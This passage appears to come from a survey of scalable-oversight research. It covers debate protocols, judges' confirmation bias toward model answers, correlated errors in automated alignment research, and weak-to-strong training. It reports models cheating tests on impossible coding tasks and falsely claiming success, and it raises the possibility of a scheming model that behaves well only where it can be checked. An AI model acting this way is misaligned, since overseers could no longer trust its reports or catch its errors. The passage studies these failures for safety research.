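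The protocol from Li, Xun and colleagues exposes debaters who misreport what the human judge would conclude, but it does not correct the judge's own mistakes, because the judge's answer to the last sub-claim is final. The debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also ends with a human judgment. Li, Xun and colleagues prove that, for these problems, no protocol can use substantially fewer queries than theirs if it can only question the judge and knows nothing about how the judge decides. Progress would require using some structure in people's judgments, though not necessarily a list of their mistakes.

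### What people do with a model's answer

All of these protocols assume that the judge's errors are fixed before the debate begins, but people's errors may depend on what they believe about the model. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) first reanalyses a study by Bowman and colleagues (2022). In that study, people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone, which seemed to show that people could find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

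On factual questions, however, people who ended with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average) than people who ended with a wrong one (5.6). Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose people know the answers to 40% of yes-or-no questions and would guess the rest, which makes them 70% accurate alone, while the model is 75% accurate both on the questions they know and on those they don't. If they accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, they would score 85% without ever finding a mistake by questioning the model. The benefit shrinks as the model makes fewer mistakes on questions people can answer themselves.

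The same explanation doesn't apply to Bowman and colleagues' other task, in which people answered questions about long stories they didn't have time to finish reading. In that task, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose the correct one 75% of the time.

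| Experiment | Help for the judges | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, 192 people | Conversation with the model | 69% |
| Preliminary, 192 people | Conversation, after reading the model's arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Main, 106 people | The model's answer and online research | 74% |
| Main, 106 people | The same, plus research questions suggested by the model | 73% |

Judges who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 75%. In the main experiment, each person had 48 questions and about 20 minutes to research each one. The model's suggested research questions made no significant difference overall. On questions the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

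People became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote that the only possible conclusion was that the AI was correct, because nothing specifically disputed its answer.

The extended version of the paper (2025) shows how well such judges would work as a reward check. In the preliminary experiment, they failed to reject 120 of the model's 192 wrong answers, and in 20 of the other 72 cases the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. They also rejected about 18% of its correct answers. These rates give a J of roughly 0.2. The judges' errors tend to favour what the model already believes, so training on their verdicts would reinforce many of its mistakes, whereas random errors at the same rates would only slow a student's learning.

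In one encouraging exploratory analysis, reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate on questions that the model had got wrong. But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and the probabilities they gave for their answers were less accurate than those of people who had not read the arguments.

Experiments with language models as judges found a similar trade-off. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. When the model chose which answer to argue for, weak judges did slightly better with consultancy than with debate if the answer was right, but much worse if it was wrong. Debate may therefore help most with systematic errors, though it may not keep up with better models. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a comparison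 of four oversight games found debate the most successful at a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four as the overseen model grew stronger.

Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested simple methods, non-expert judges and questions with two possible answers, so their results are weak evidence against more elaborate schemes. The models they used were also far behind current ones. Still, they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with a leading model that simply gave its answer and argued for it.

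Judges' accuracy alone would not show whether a protocol works. Judges may do worse on hard questions because they become less consistent or because false arguments persuade them, and only the second gives debaters a reason to be dishonest. *FindTheFlaws* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides five datasets for telling these two causes apart. Experts have marked the errors in many of the datasets' solutions, so researchers can check whether a judge who rejected a solution found the real flaw.

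### Errors in automated alignment research

The stakes are higher when the work under review is AI safety research. Several proposals would have AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to make their successors safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that this could lead people to trust a dangerous model even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

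Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, safe model says about a far more capable one. Agents that learn such tasks from human feedback will make the mistakes that reviewers approve of. Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find:

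- Training for approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.
- Agents may make unfamiliar kinds of mistake, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the tested model that it is in a test.
- Agents with the same weights and training data make correlated errors.
- Agents can produce more research than people have time to check.
- Some arguments may be beyond what people can follow.

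Correct papers can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors were independent, all ten would wrongly clear it about once in 10 million cases. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail when it is, the risk is at least one in 20. Irving's rule allows for errors that occur together, but only up to a fraction ε of the questions. A false assumption behind every paper would cause errors on a larger fraction than any useful ε.

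In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't depend on this, because the result that exposed the mistake might be a catastrophe. They also object that existing oversight schemes assume a person can judge each small question clearly and correctly, and that these schemes offer no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

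This is an argument rather than a measurement. Evidence that models share more mistakes than people do supports one step in it, and the finding that training can make wrong answers more convincing supports another. Bowkis and colleagues also cite current failures. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so these failures are only indirect evidence about errors that nobody catches.

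Nobody has yet shown that automated research would contain more undetected errors than human research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this on finished research projects that are too recent for the agents to have seen in training. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with help from agents, tries to find them.

### Combining oversight with weak-to-strong training

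Better oversight makes labels more accurate, while weak-to-strong training is meant to produce a good student from labels that are still inaccurate. In a LessWrong post that followed Burns and colleagues' paper, Ansh argued that researchers should treat these as one problem and combine the methods. The post gives two examples.

In the first scheme, a model criticises two responses, then a rater chooses between them and states how confident they are. The reward model learns only from the confident choices. This assumes that raters are more often right when they are confident. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, a similar filter helped only when the labels were not much better than guesses. Research made Recchia and colleagues' judges more confident in wrong answers, which is another reason to be cautious about relying on confidence.

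In the second scheme, a person divides a task among several copies of a language model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the person and copies working together. Developers add random noise to the labels, hoping the stronger model will learn something more robust than a simulation of its supervisor. Dividing the task may well improve the labels, but adding noise did not make Burns and colleagues' language models more accurate.

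*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a version of weak-to-strong training that uses debate. Two models argue for and against an answer to a SciQ question over several rounds. A weak model reads their final explanations and decides whether the answer is right, and a strong student learns from its decisions. Because the judge is a model rather than a human, the experiment can't show whether debate would correct a human misconception.

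Ansh also suggests training models in fields that are as difficult as alignment research but easier to check, such as designing secure cryptography, so that people give labels only where their judgment is good. This assumes that what the models learn carries over to alignment research. That assumption is hard to test because nobody can reliably grade the models' work there. A scheming model might also recognise which fields people can check and behave well only in those.

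A commenter on the post suggests that the student look for its supervisor's mistakes itself. If it can't tell whether raters want correct answers or flattering ones, it could find questions where the two differ and raters can judge easily, then ask for labels on those. The labels would be evidence against the hypothesis that raters simply prefer flattery. They would not rule out a human simulator, which also predicts that raters will choose the correct answer on easy questions but repeats their mistakes on hard ones.
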